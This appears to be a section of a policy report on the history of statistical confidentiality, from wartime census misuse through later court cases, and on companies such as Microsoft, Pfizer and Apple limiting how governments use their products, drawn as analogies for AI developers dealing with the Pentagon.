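Early that year the Bureau sent one of its statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to California to work with the army. He obtained a duplicate set of punch cards on Japanese Americans and used them to count how many lived in each small area. The Bureau provided figures for areas as small as a city block. According to a 1980 memo by Vincent Barabba, then the Bureau's director, a government report on the removal had called the 1940 census the most important single source of information for it. The Bureau later published almost all of these figures, but the army got them much sooner.

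Some of this work began before Congress suspended confidentiality. In January 1942 Capt told an advisory committee that the law required him to keep information about individuals secret, but that if the defence authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". On March 21, shortly before the Second War Powers Act became law, he sent Dedrick a telegram telling him not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". Historians first blamed Dedrick for the Bureau's conduct, as Anderson and Seltzer admit they did before they found that he was following Capt's instructions.

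In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, Prewitt explained that the tables revealed nobody's identity but showed the army which blocks to visit. Suppose a city has 200,000 people on 2,000 blocks, and 2,000 of them belong to the group the army wants. Without a table, soldiers have to check an average of 100 people for each one they find. If a table shows that 1,800 of the group live on just 40 blocks, soldiers can check the 4,000 people there and find about one in every two, which makes the search about 45 times as efficient.

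For this reason, Anderson and Seltzer add a category between individual records and totals. They use "meso data" for tables covering areas so small that somebody can use them to find and target a vulnerable group. Habermann had argued that all statistics help some people and hurt others. Anderson and Seltzer accept this for tables used to decide, say, how much money each town gets, but not for tables used to hunt people down. Their distinction seems right, though it is harder to apply than a ban on releasing names, because the agency has to consider what the customer will do with the table. In 1942 that was not difficult, because the Bureau knew why the army wanted the figures.

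Habermann also suggested that the government of the day saw the removal as serving the common good. But officials disagreed about it even then. Hoover, whose FBI had wanted access to census records, thought nobody had made the security case for a mass evacuation, and an experienced naval intelligence officer also saw no need for one. A federal commission later blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. So the policy Capt was carrying out did not have the support of every responsible official.

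### The Arab American tables

The process was much more casual in 2002 and 2003, when the Census Bureau gave customs officials tables showing where Arab Americans lived. According to the Bureau's account in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States* (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007), a junior employee at the Department of Homeland Security could not get the figures from the Bureau's public website and asked a junior employee at the Bureau for help. The Bureau's employee made the tables and sent them.

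The second table ran to more than a thousand pages. In April 2004, four months after sending it, a Bureau analyst emailed the customs agency: "My superiors are now asking questions about the usage of that data". An official there replied that the figures were for choosing airport signs. The public learned of this in July, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained the emails through a freedom of information request and described them in *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*.

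The explanation is hard to believe. El-Badry and Swanson note that the tables included cities without airports, and that 98 percent of Arab Americans spoke English fluently according to the 2000 census. EPIC found no sign that the department had asked about any other ethnic group. Clemetson's *Coalition Seeks Action on Shared Data on Arab-Americans* reports that the customs commissioner, Robert Bonner, said the department had. If he was right, the story about signs is more plausible, but it still doesn't explain why the tables included cities without airports.

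This case is much less serious than the one in 1942, because there is no evidence that anyone used these tables to arrest or question people, and a more skilled official could have made them on the public website.

Habermann first said that the Bureau worried about how others used its information but had no authority to decide who got it, according to Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security*. Within months, however, the Bureau announced that it would stop making tables on ethnic groups and other sensitive populations for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so it apparently did have the authority to refuse such work. The customs agency began requiring a senior official to approve any request for sensitive census information. Both changes were internal policies, which a later director or commissioner could reverse.

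### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

A census counts people at intervals to describe the population. A population register is a permanent list of residents that officials use to run services, so it has to identify individuals and stay up to date. The Netherlands had an unusually thorough register before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used it to find Jews.

On February 3, 1941, the Dutch authorities, acting on Nazi orders, announced that all Jews had to register with their municipality. Almost everyone complied, since they did not know what was coming. Officials added the information to each person's card and attached a tab marked "J" or "B" to make it easy to find. By August they had 160,820 registrations, which they divided into 140,552 Jews, 14,549 "half-Jews" and 5,719 "quarter-Jews", according to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*.

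Jacob Lentz, the civil servant in charge of the register, also designed an identity card that was nearly impossible to forge. Police could check each card's number against the register, so even a very good forgery could fail, as the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* explains. Lentz's office also helped produce "dot maps" showing how many Jews lived in each district. The SS used the records, cards and maps to draw up lists for transports to the extermination camps, according to Bulmash's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities*.

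The 1941 registration was a compulsory registration of named people, although an occupation-era report, which the history education site Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces in translation, called it a "census". No statistical office had promised to keep their answers secret, so it provides little evidence of how well promises of statistical confidentiality hold. Registers and statistics were not very separate in the Netherlands, though. Methorst headed both the Central Statistical Office and the inspectorate for the register when *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936) presented the Dutch system to German readers.

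A confidentiality law would not have helped much against an occupier that could overrule it. The surest protection would have been for the government not to hold such a complete list of its people. A modern state would find this difficult, since it uses such lists to collect taxes and pay pensions, but the risk exists even if the government that builds the list is trustworthy.

El-Badry and Swanson report that public distrust later led the Dutch government to postpone its 1981 census indefinitely, and that it produced figures for 2001 by combining surveys with administrative records. Those figures therefore included people who had refused to answer a census taker, because they were based partly on records those people could not avoid.

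### Pooling federal data in 2025 and 2026

Most recent US disputes over personal data have involved agencies that collect it to run programmes, not to produce statistics. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records more freely with one another and to give officials he designated full access to them, as far as the law allowed. That June, the Supreme Court let staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued.

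The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) 47,289 taxpayer records. Tax returns have their own confidentiality law, which Congress tightened after Watergate. It allows disclosure for some purposes if the requesting agency meets certain conditions, including supplying the taxpayer's address. For more than nine in ten of these records, the IRS never checked whether ICE had supplied a real address, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). ICE had also named the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million of its requests. The caucus is not a neutral source, since it led a brief against the sharing, but the Treasury's inspector general also found that the agencies' agreement did not meet confidentiality requirements, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards,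 TIGTA Says*.

Capt got Congress to change the law first, but the IRS used an existing exception and skipped the checks that kept it narrow. District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the sharing in November 2025. On September 8, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld her order, ruling that the IRS's process "indisputably contravenes" the law. The court found the government's complaint about the burden of the order weak, and warned that employees who deliberately disclose protected tax records face civil and criminal penalties.

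Seventeen days later the same court ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic, so it does not always side with or against the executive. The tax law requires agencies to take specific steps, and judges could see that the IRS had not taken them. The FASCSA case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate" and on what the Pentagon considered necessary for national security, which gave the judges more reason to defer. But even the clear tax law did not prevent the first transfer, and the judge's order stopped the sharing only after ICE had received tens of thousands of records.

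The Census Bureau, a statistical agency, has come under a different kind of pressure. On August 18, 2026, it published a report that compared voter records with citizenship records and claimed to find about 24,000 noncitizens who had voted in 2020. Trump said this proved he had won that election. In a September 4 letter, House Oversight Democrats (2026) demanded that the Bureau withdraw the report. They are Trump's political opponents, and some of their information came from unnamed informants, but several of their criticisms do not depend on trusting them. The report named no authors and did not list all its data sources or discuss possible errors in matching the records. Its 24,000 cases are about 15 in every 100,000 votes cast, so wrongly matching that share of voters could produce the entire result.

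The Bureau cited a 1902 law that lets it gather statistics on crime and on the "defective, dependent, and delinquent classes". The Democrats reply that this law covers questions in the ten-yearly census, not merging government files with a commercial voter list. They also say the Bureau brought in at least six people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute for a wider project that may use census data. The institute backed the government against Anthropic. The rule that only sworn staff may see individual answers gives little protection if the administration can choose whom the Bureau swears in.

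The published result was a total, so it may well comply with Title 13. But to count noncitizen voters, the Bureau had to decide which individuals were noncitizens and had voted. It presumably has, or could easily recreate, a file of about 24,000 people whom it suspects of a crime. Title 13 should keep that file from prosecutors, who could use it to find people to charge.

The next census may collect more sensitive answers. The administration has proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 headcount, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. In October CREW, a Washington watchdog group, objected to the Bureau's plan to collect information on people's legal status. Title 13 would keep a family's answer from ICE, but ICE could still see a published table showing which neighbourhoods have the most people without legal status.

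## When did statistical confidentiality hold, and why?

The confidentiality law of 1929 faced its first known test within a year. The Women's Bureau, an office in the Labor Department that studied women's working conditions, wanted a list of women living in Rochester, New York, with their addresses, occupations and employment status. Anderson and Seltzer recount that the Census Bureau asked the attorney general, who confirmed in 1930 that it could refuse. Hardly anyone would have expected the Women's Bureau to harm the women on the list, and before 1929 the Census Bureau would probably have provided it for such a good cause.

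In 1947, amid growing fear of communist infiltration, Attorney General Tom Clark asked the Census Bureau for information about certain individuals on behalf of the FBI. The Bureau refused, although its director was still J. C. Capt, who had lobbied to open census records during the war. The wartime exception lapsed that March, so the 1929 rules applied again. Nothing suggests that Capt had come to value confidentiality. Late that year the Munitions Board, a military supply agency, asked for firms' census answers, and officials eventually agreed to share them only with each firm's consent. Peace may explain part of the change, since Capt could no longer use the war to justify bending the rules.

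In 1950 the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for information about people in a neighbourhood where it hoped to house President Truman during White House renovations. Ed Goldfield, a census official, refused. The Census Bureau (1999) listed this refusal as part of its "unbroken record" of protecting privacy, but it had failed to protect privacy in 1943.

### Antitrust lawyers and two kinds of promise

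In the 1950s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, tried to get information that companies had given to statisticians. They got it from the Bureau of Mines but not from the Census Bureau.

The Bureau of Mines collected figures from oil companies, which could tick a box to keep their answers confidential from everyone except defence agencies. In February 1957 Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for all of the bureau's petroleum files. The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, objected that companies would stop answering, and his superiors at the Interior Department backed him. Brownell, one of President Eisenhower's closest advisers, asked again in August, and the Interior Department gave in. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies, but in 1960 a judge acquitted them all before the defence had presented its case. Anderson and Seltzer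 found no evidence that the statistical records played any part in the trial.

The Census Bureau had a statute behind its promise. Goldfield refused several requests from the FTC and told its staff to check with their own lawyers, who agreed with him. A federal court in New York also found in 1958 that it had no basis for making the Commerce Department give census reports to the Justice Department. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) cites that case. (The office interprets the law for the executive branch and is part of the Justice Department.)

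Ankeny and Goldfield faced similar requests in the same decade, and both wanted to refuse. The main difference was the law. The law mattered again around 1990, when the Energy Information Administration, a statistical agency without a law like Title 13, refused to give company data to the Justice Department for an investigation of oil prices. In 1991 the department decided that the Energy Information Administration had to give such data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use, including law enforcement.

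### St. Regis and the copies in the filing cabinet

The FTC then tried to get the census answers from the companies themselves. Goldfield had suggested that it copy the census form, put its own name at the top and send it out. Goldfield recalled the FTC's staff replying that this wouldn't work, since companies answered the census honestly only because they trusted the promise of confidentiality. The Bureau had been sending companies a spare form marked "Keep this copy for your files", and the FTC started demanding those copies.

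St. Regis, a paper manufacturer, refused to hand over its census copies. The FTC had been investigating since 1956 whether the company's purchases of other firms broke antitrust law, and by 1960 the copies were the main thing St. Regis still withheld. A federal appeals court had just sided with another company in a similar dispute, writing that the United States "has given its word and should be permitted to keep it". A different appeals court ruled against St. Regis, and the Supreme Court took the case to resolve the disagreement.

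Federal agencies disagreed about whether the law protected the copies. The Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of the Budget thought it did, while the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers thought it did not. The solicitor general, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, supported confidentiality. The Court nevertheless ruled for the FTC, six to three, in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961).

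Tom Clark, the former attorney general who had wanted census records for the FBI in 1947, wrote the opinion. He pointed out that the confidentiality section of the census law named only the commerce secretary and the department's staff. It restricted what they did with the forms they received but did not protect a copy in a company's files. Similarly, the tax office had to keep tax returns secret, but a court could demand the taxpayer's copy. Other laws explicitly kept certain reports out of court, so Congress knew how to write such a protection. The FTC could also have required the company to supply the same facts again.

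St. Regis had also relied on two government promises. The Bureau had printed on the form that the report could not be used "for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation", and President Hoover had promised in a 1929 proclamation that nobody would be harmed by answering. Clark held that neither promise could extend the law.

In dissent, Justice Hugo Black observed that the Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone. If the promise bound only the Bureau, it protected companies only from things the Bureau was never going to do. He accused the government of "picayunish haggling" over its own promise. Black's reading of the promise is more convincing than Clark's, but Clark was probably right about the statute, so the Bureau had promised more than the law let it deliver.

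The justices do not seem to have thought much was at stake. Anderson and Seltzer found the memorandum in which Clark proposed the ruling to his colleagues. Seven of its eight pages were about the company's stalling and the resulting fines, which came to roughly $57,000 at $100 a day. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that the question of the copies was "not so terribly important", because a company could destroy them.

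The Census Bureau thought it was very important. Its director, Richard Scammon, had told the Justice Department in June 1961 that some of the largest companies were no longer sending in reports for a few of its basic statistics. He was trying to get the department to back down, so he had reason to stress the damage. Still, this is rare evidence of what happens when respondents learn of a real threat to the confidentiality of their answers, and it suggests a much larger effect than the few percentage points found in surveys of household privacy worries.

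Congress held hearings in the summer of 1962 and heard from dozens of witnesses, including trade associations, economists and statisticians. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted instead to open the original forms to antitrust investigators too. He compared the existing system to departments of one government playing "blind man's buff". Scammon told the committee that companies would no longer answer honestly once they knew investigators would read the forms, which would undermine Celler's argument for sharing them.

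Congress sided with Scammon, and President Kennedy signed the amendment on October 15, ten months after the ruling. The amendment bars other government agencies from demanding the copies and keeps them out of legal proceedings unless the person or company consents.

### A search warrant and two lawsuits

In 1980 four FBI agents entered the Census Bureau's office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize census documents. According to the Census Bureau, an employee held them off until her superiors had settled the matter with the FBI, and the agents got no confidential information. In the meantime, the protection of the forms depended on her knowing the law and being willing to refuse the agents.

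The same census led to a case about whether the Bureau could keep its records from local governments. According to the count, Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, had lost population. Both suspected that the Bureau had recorded occupied homes as empty, an error that could cost them federal money, and they wanted its address lists to check. Essex County requested the lists under the Freedom of Information Act, and Denver sought them in a lawsuit. Lower courts ordered safeguards, such as an oath of secrecy for the local staff who would see the lists.

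In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Census Bureau. It held that the law gives the Bureau no discretion to disclose what people have told it, even without their names, and that this protection covers lists of vacant addresses. The local governments seeking the lists wanted only to improve the count, but the Court reasoned that the public would not care about the reason for a disclosure.

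The ruling is a strong precedent, but the case was not a very hard test of confidentiality. The requests came from city officials, not the FBI or the army. The Bureau also had its own reason to refuse, because about 50 local governments were suing over the 1980 count and the lists might have exposed mistakes in it. The justices added that Congress "can authorize disclosure."

### The Patriot Act

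Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Section 215 allowed the FBI to ask a secret court for "any tangible things" it needed for certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. The government later used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A census form is a tangible thing, so the Commerce Department's chief lawyer asked the Justice Department whether the act could force the commerce secretary to hand over census answers.

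The Office of Legal Counsel replied in January 2010 that it could not. The office admitted that the words of section 215 could be read to include census records. But it explained that for more than sixty years the executive branch had presumed that a general law about access to information does not override the specific protection for the census. In 1944 the acting attorney general had applied that presumption to a law that gave the National Archives charge of government records and repealed all inconsistent laws. He decided that the archivist could take custody of census forms but still had to keep them secret. The office's *Relationship Between Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996* (1999) reached a similar result for a law that stops government bodies from restricting the flow of information about people's immigration status to the immigration authorities.

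Section 508 of the Patriot Act made the argument stronger. In that section, Congress created an exception for education surveys by writing that investigators' new power applied "notwithstanding" the confidentiality rules. It wrote no such exception for the census. When Congress amended section 215 a few years later, it required senior approval for requests for especially sensitive records, such as library, medical and tax records. Census records were not on the list, which suggests that nobody in Congress thought section 215 applied to them.

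The education exception also shows the limits of statutory protection, since Congress removed the surveys' protection in a single section of a long bill. The National Academies note that the exception, even unused, does not help agencies win people's trust. It may have gone unused because of restraint, or just because surveys of schools and students contain little that a terrorism investigator wants.

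The FBI agreed with the Commerce Department about the census, but the Justice Department's National Security Division, which represents the government before the secret court, argued that a judge could order the secretary to disclose the answers. The office's opinion bound the division, but it was an internal document that the office could later replace. It also did not address census information that investigators might intercept or get from someone else, because the Commerce Department had not asked about it.

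The public did not see the opinion until 2015, because the EFF, a digital rights group, had to sue for four years to get it. In 2018 a congressman asked whether the Justice Department still agreed with the opinion, and a department lawyer suggested in an email that it say little in reply, in case the issue came up again. The email came out in a lawsuit over the census, as Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* describes. Congress let section 215 lapse in 2020, but the opinion's reasoning would apply to any similar law.

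### The German census ruling

West Germany planned a census for April 1983. The census law let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers, and let statistical offices pass some personal data to other parts of government. Many people threatened to boycott the census, and others complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start.

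In December the court upheld most of the census but struck down the sharing rules. It derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. Under this right, people should generally be able to decide who learns what about them, and the state may override this only through a clear law that serves an important public interest. The court accepted that statisticians cannot always know in advance how they will use their data, so it required them to keep the data strictly separate from administration and to remove names as early as possible. The law had forbidden officials to use the register corrections against the people who had answered, but the court did not think this was enough.

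Parliament wrote a new law and Germany held the census in 1987. The ruling gave Germans a right that Americans do not have under Title 13. The right is not absolute, but lawmakers who want to weaken it have to satisfy judges as well as win a majority. When the German parliament tried to permit data sharing by an ordinary vote, a court stopped it before anyone had filled in a form. The US Congress could suspend census confidentiality with such a vote, as it did in 1942.

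### What the successes have in common

The table compares these cases with the breaches. It omits any breach that officials kept secret, and those who broke a clear law had the most reason to hide it.

| Case | Did a statute forbid it? | Could an outside court rule? | Could staff be punished? | Did the agency's leaders resist? | Emergency? | Would people find out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
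| Draft cases, 1917–18 | No | It had no statute to enforce | Not if the director approved | No | War | Partly, through prosecutions | Broken |
| Women in Rochester, 1930 | Yes | Nobody asked one | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | Held |
| Wartime names, 1942–43 | No, Congress had suspended it | It had no statute to enforce | No | No | War | Only after 64 years | Broken |
| FBI request, 1947 | Yes | Nobody asked one | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | Held |
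| Oil company records, 1957–58 | Not clearly | Nobody asked one | Unclear | Yes, but superiors overruled them | No | Officials kept it quiet | Broken |
| Census reports for antitrust cases, 1950s | Yes | Yes, and it refused access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in court | Held |
| Companies' census copies, 1961 | Not for copies | Yes, and it allowed access | Only census staff | Yes | No | Yes, in court | Broken, then repaired |
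| Colorado Springs, 1980 | Yes | A court had issued the warrant | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Held |
| Address lists, 1982 | Yes | Yes, and it refused access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in court | Held |
| German census, 1983 | No, it allowed sharing | Yes, and it struck the law down | Not for legal sharing | No | No | Yes | Held |
| Arab American tables, 2002–03 | Not for tables | It had no statute to enforce | Not for tables | Only afterwards | Yes | Yes, through a records request | Legal, but damaged trust |
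| Patriot Act, 2010 | Yes | Only a secret one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Held |

In all six American cases where the promise of confidentiality held, a statute clearly forbade what the other agency wanted. In the five where it failed, the statute was missing, suspended or too narrow. Six successes are not many, though. Even if clear statutes failed one time in three, they would still hold six times in a row about 9 percent of the time. The transfer of tax records to immigration authorities in 2025 also shows that officials sometimes ignore a clear law until a court stops them.

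A government that wants the data badly enough may change the law first, as in 1942, so the missing statute is partly a result of strong pressure for the data. But a statute still makes the government go to Congress, and Anderson and Seltzer describe a campaign against the 1929 law that took more than two years to succeed.

A statute's wording matters as much as its existence. The effective laws in the table named the information they protected and left officials no discretion. Requesters did better when they found a route the law did not cover, such as a company's own copy or a table for each ZIP code. Congress closed the first gap by statute, but the Census Bureau closed the second only through an internal policy.

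A director's courage seems to matter less than clear legal protection. Ankeny fought hard for the oil companies' records without a clear statute and lost, while Capt, who had little sympathy for confidentiality, refused the FBI once the law bound him again. Resistance sometimes works without much legal backing. In the early 1900s a census director refused an order from the secretary of his department to show manufacturers' forms to investigators, and the cabinet backed him. Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the 1920s, is said to have answered a congressman's threat to subpoena his records with "You do, and I'll burn them first". But these men had to rely on their superiors' support or on someone backing down.

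It is hard to tell how much the threat of prison adds, because the penalties came in with the statute itself. They probably matter most for junior employees like the one in Colorado Springs, who have to decide on the spot and have little power.

Courts have a mixed record of protecting statistical confidentiality. In 1961 they let the government obtain companies' own copies of their census reports, but in 1982 they kept census records confidential. Both times, the judges mostly followed the text of the statute. Several important refusals never reached a court because the executive branch's own lawyers resolved them. A court is most useful when an agency wants to comply with an improper request, but somebody outside the agency has to know about the request and have the right to sue. The German court could do more than the American ones because it was applying a constitutional right.

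The worst American breaches happened during the two world wars. The Patriot Act opinion is the only case in the table where confidentiality held during a declared emergency, and it came more than eight years after the September 11 attacks. Nobody is known to have made a serious demand for individual census answers in the months just after the attacks, so the rules may not have been tested under the most pressure.

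Publicity did more to repair breaches than to prevent them. The St. Regis dispute took place in open court, and Congress fixed the law within a year. The Bureau of Mines gave up its records quietly, and statistical agencies generally did not get a comparable law until 2002. Anderson and Seltzer think Congress has usually been more supportive of confidentiality than the executive branch or the courts once a dispute becomes public. The 1942 vote is a large exception. The companies at risk in 1962 had lawyers, trade associations and the option of refusing to answer voluntary surveys. Japanese Americans in 1942 had no comparable influence over Congress, and they had already given their answers.

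## Have other companies held governments to limits on what they sold?

An AI developer is a private company, so it is closer to other suppliers that have told a government what it may not do with their products than to a census office that turns away the FBI, since that office is itself part of the state. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, drug makers have tried for years to keep their products out of American execution chambers, and Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a phone. But most American telephone companies helped the government spy without warrants after 2001.

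### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its cloud service, Azure, for mass surveillance of civilians. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. People in the unit summed up the project as "A million calls an hour". The Irish Examiner reported that the recordings filled as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre (*Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*). If calls averaged two minutes and took up about a megabyte each, that is roughly eleven months of calls at that rate.

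According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry once that year and found "no evidence" of a breach. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an article from the human rights institute IHRB, attributes that result partly to a lack of candour from the employees who knew the most. Some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200 and were adapting Azure to its needs. OpenAI is counting on engineers who work alongside the Pentagon to notice misuse, but Microsoft's engineers in a similar position seem to have kept quiet.

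After the August story, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which did not examine the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Microsoft, 2025) that the investigators had relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed that the ministry was using AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands, but not whose voices were on the recordings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticised this gap. Still, the records were consistent with a detailed press story, and Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

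On September 25 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August story, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and the cutoff had done no operational damage. Officials would probably say that even if it were false, but the dates support them. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* predicted that changing providers would take months, which may well be true of the software and training, if not of the recordings.

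In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion Israeli government cloud contract called Project Nimbus. According to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract forbids both companies from cutting Israel off, even if it breaches their terms of service, and they would face lawsuits and heavy penalties if they tried. The Israeli finance ministry's analysis found that the government could use any service as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israel therefore had a lawful-use clause almost five years before Hegseth demanded one. Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, but The Intercept (2024) had already reported that "adjusted" terms, drafted together with Israel, replaced Google's usual ones.

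Microsoft lost business to Amazon and Google, which had given up the right to object. Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to those two companies by May 2026, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Some of that would have happened anyway, since Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender years before. The defence ministry is still a customer, and both sides reportedly want to renew their contract at the end of this year on a smaller scale. According to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), the cutoff had strengthened Prime Minister Netanyahu's case for making Israel's security industries self-sufficient.

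Microsoft also changed its own organisation. The head of its Israeli office left after an internal investigation, as did several managers responsible for governance. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Checking before the sale makes sense because a company has more influence over a customer that doesn't yet have the product.

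Microsoft had two advantages that an AI developer selling to the Pentagon may lack. First, it ran the servers, so it could see an enormous archive in its own records, whereas Anthropic had no such records of activity on classified networks. Second, its customer was a foreign government, Israel, which could take its business elsewhere but could not blacklist Microsoft across the American defence industry.

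### Drug makers and lethal injection

In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of sodium thiopental, stopped producing the anaesthetic, which most states with the death penalty used in lethal injections. They switched to another sedative, pentobarbital, but its Danish maker, Lundbeck, stopped distributors from supplying it to prisons later that year. The European Union began requiring licences to export such drugs.

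Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015. In a January 2016 letter to the US securities regulator, Pfizer (2016) resisted a shareholder proposal that alleged "critical flaws" in Hospira's controls on distribution. That May, it announced its own controls. Its published policy (Pfizer, 2016) restricts sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who must agree not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers must certify that they will use the drugs only for prescribed patient care, and Pfizer monitors where the drugs go.

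By then more than 20 American and European manufacturers had taken similar steps, and Pfizer was the last open-market source of execution drugs, according to GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016). Two national pharmacists' associations also opposed taking part in executions, the Catholic magazine America reported. AI developers have not been nearly as united. But the drug makers lost little by refusing, because a state needs only a few doses a year and selling them brings bad publicity. States could hardly punish Pfizer, because their hospitals need its medicines.

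South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, and its officials blamed the drug shortage. But executions nationally had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, the year before Hospira stopped production, and the decline had other causes, including fewer death sentences.

States responded by looking for suppliers that cared less about their reputations, or whose reputations the state could protect. Many turned to compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order. These pharmacies answer to state regulators instead of the federal Food and Drug Administration, according to *Rise of Execution Secrecy* (2015). Legislatures then hid these sellers' identities. Thirteen states passed new secrecy laws between January 2011 and 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Behind the Curtain*. Of the 17 states that carried out lethal injections in that period,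 16 concealed where their drugs came from. Georgia classes information about its executions as a "state secret", according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*.

Some states illegally imported drugs for executions. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration seized shipments bound for Texas and Arizona. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency had no authority over drugs meant for executions.

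States also tried new drugs. In 2017 witnesses reported problems such as gasping and heaving in more than 60 percent of executions that used one of them, the sedative midazolam. Denno (2014) argued that the likelier an execution is to be unconstitutionally cruel, the more a state wants to hide how it is done. The manufacturers' limit may therefore have made some deaths worse, although they were surely entitled to refuse. A military could do similar harm if it replaced a cautious AI developer with a careless one.

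Other states gave up on drugs for at least some executions. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024. Louisiana adopted the same method and ended a 15-year pause in executions in March 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). Idaho made the firing squad its main method, as The Intercept (2025) reported. South Carolina passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital, resumed lethal injections in 2024 and began using a firing squad the next year.

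States carried out 47 executions in 2025, after ten years with fewer than 30 each. The 2024 total was 25, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Numbers Are In* (2025). Florida, which uses lethal injection, accounted for most of the increase. Lotz (2026) reported in *America is seeing an uptick in executions* that there had been 24 more by early September 2026, with ten scheduled. Lethal injection remains by far the most common method, so states are evidently still obtaining the drugs. In November Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit, although his lawyers and some legislators had asked for a pause because of concerns about the state's drug supplier (Death Penalty Information Center, *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers*, 2026).

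Drug makers can limit how governments use their products more easily than AI developers can. An execution uses up the drug, so the state has to buy more, whereas a government can keep using a delivered model indefinitely. Pfizer can also sell to hospitals and refuse prisons, because the buyer's identity is a good guide to how the drug will be used. Identity is a weaker guide for AI, since an intelligence office may make both lawful and forbidden requests of the same model.

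### Apple and the locked phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not open it, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

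Apple had handed over data it already held, but it refused to write the software. It argued that the tool would endanger other phones, that Congress had never authorised such an order, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. Its objection was hardly about effort, since it estimated that six to ten employees could build the tool in two to four weeks. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and many other technology companies filed briefs in support. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge ruled that the All Writs Act did not allow this kind of order.

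The day before the California hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had offered another way to open the phone. A week later it said it had opened the phone, and it dropped the case. So no higher court decided whether the government can force a company to write software. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that FBI technicians had not asked all their contractors for help before the government went to court. One of those contractors was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution.

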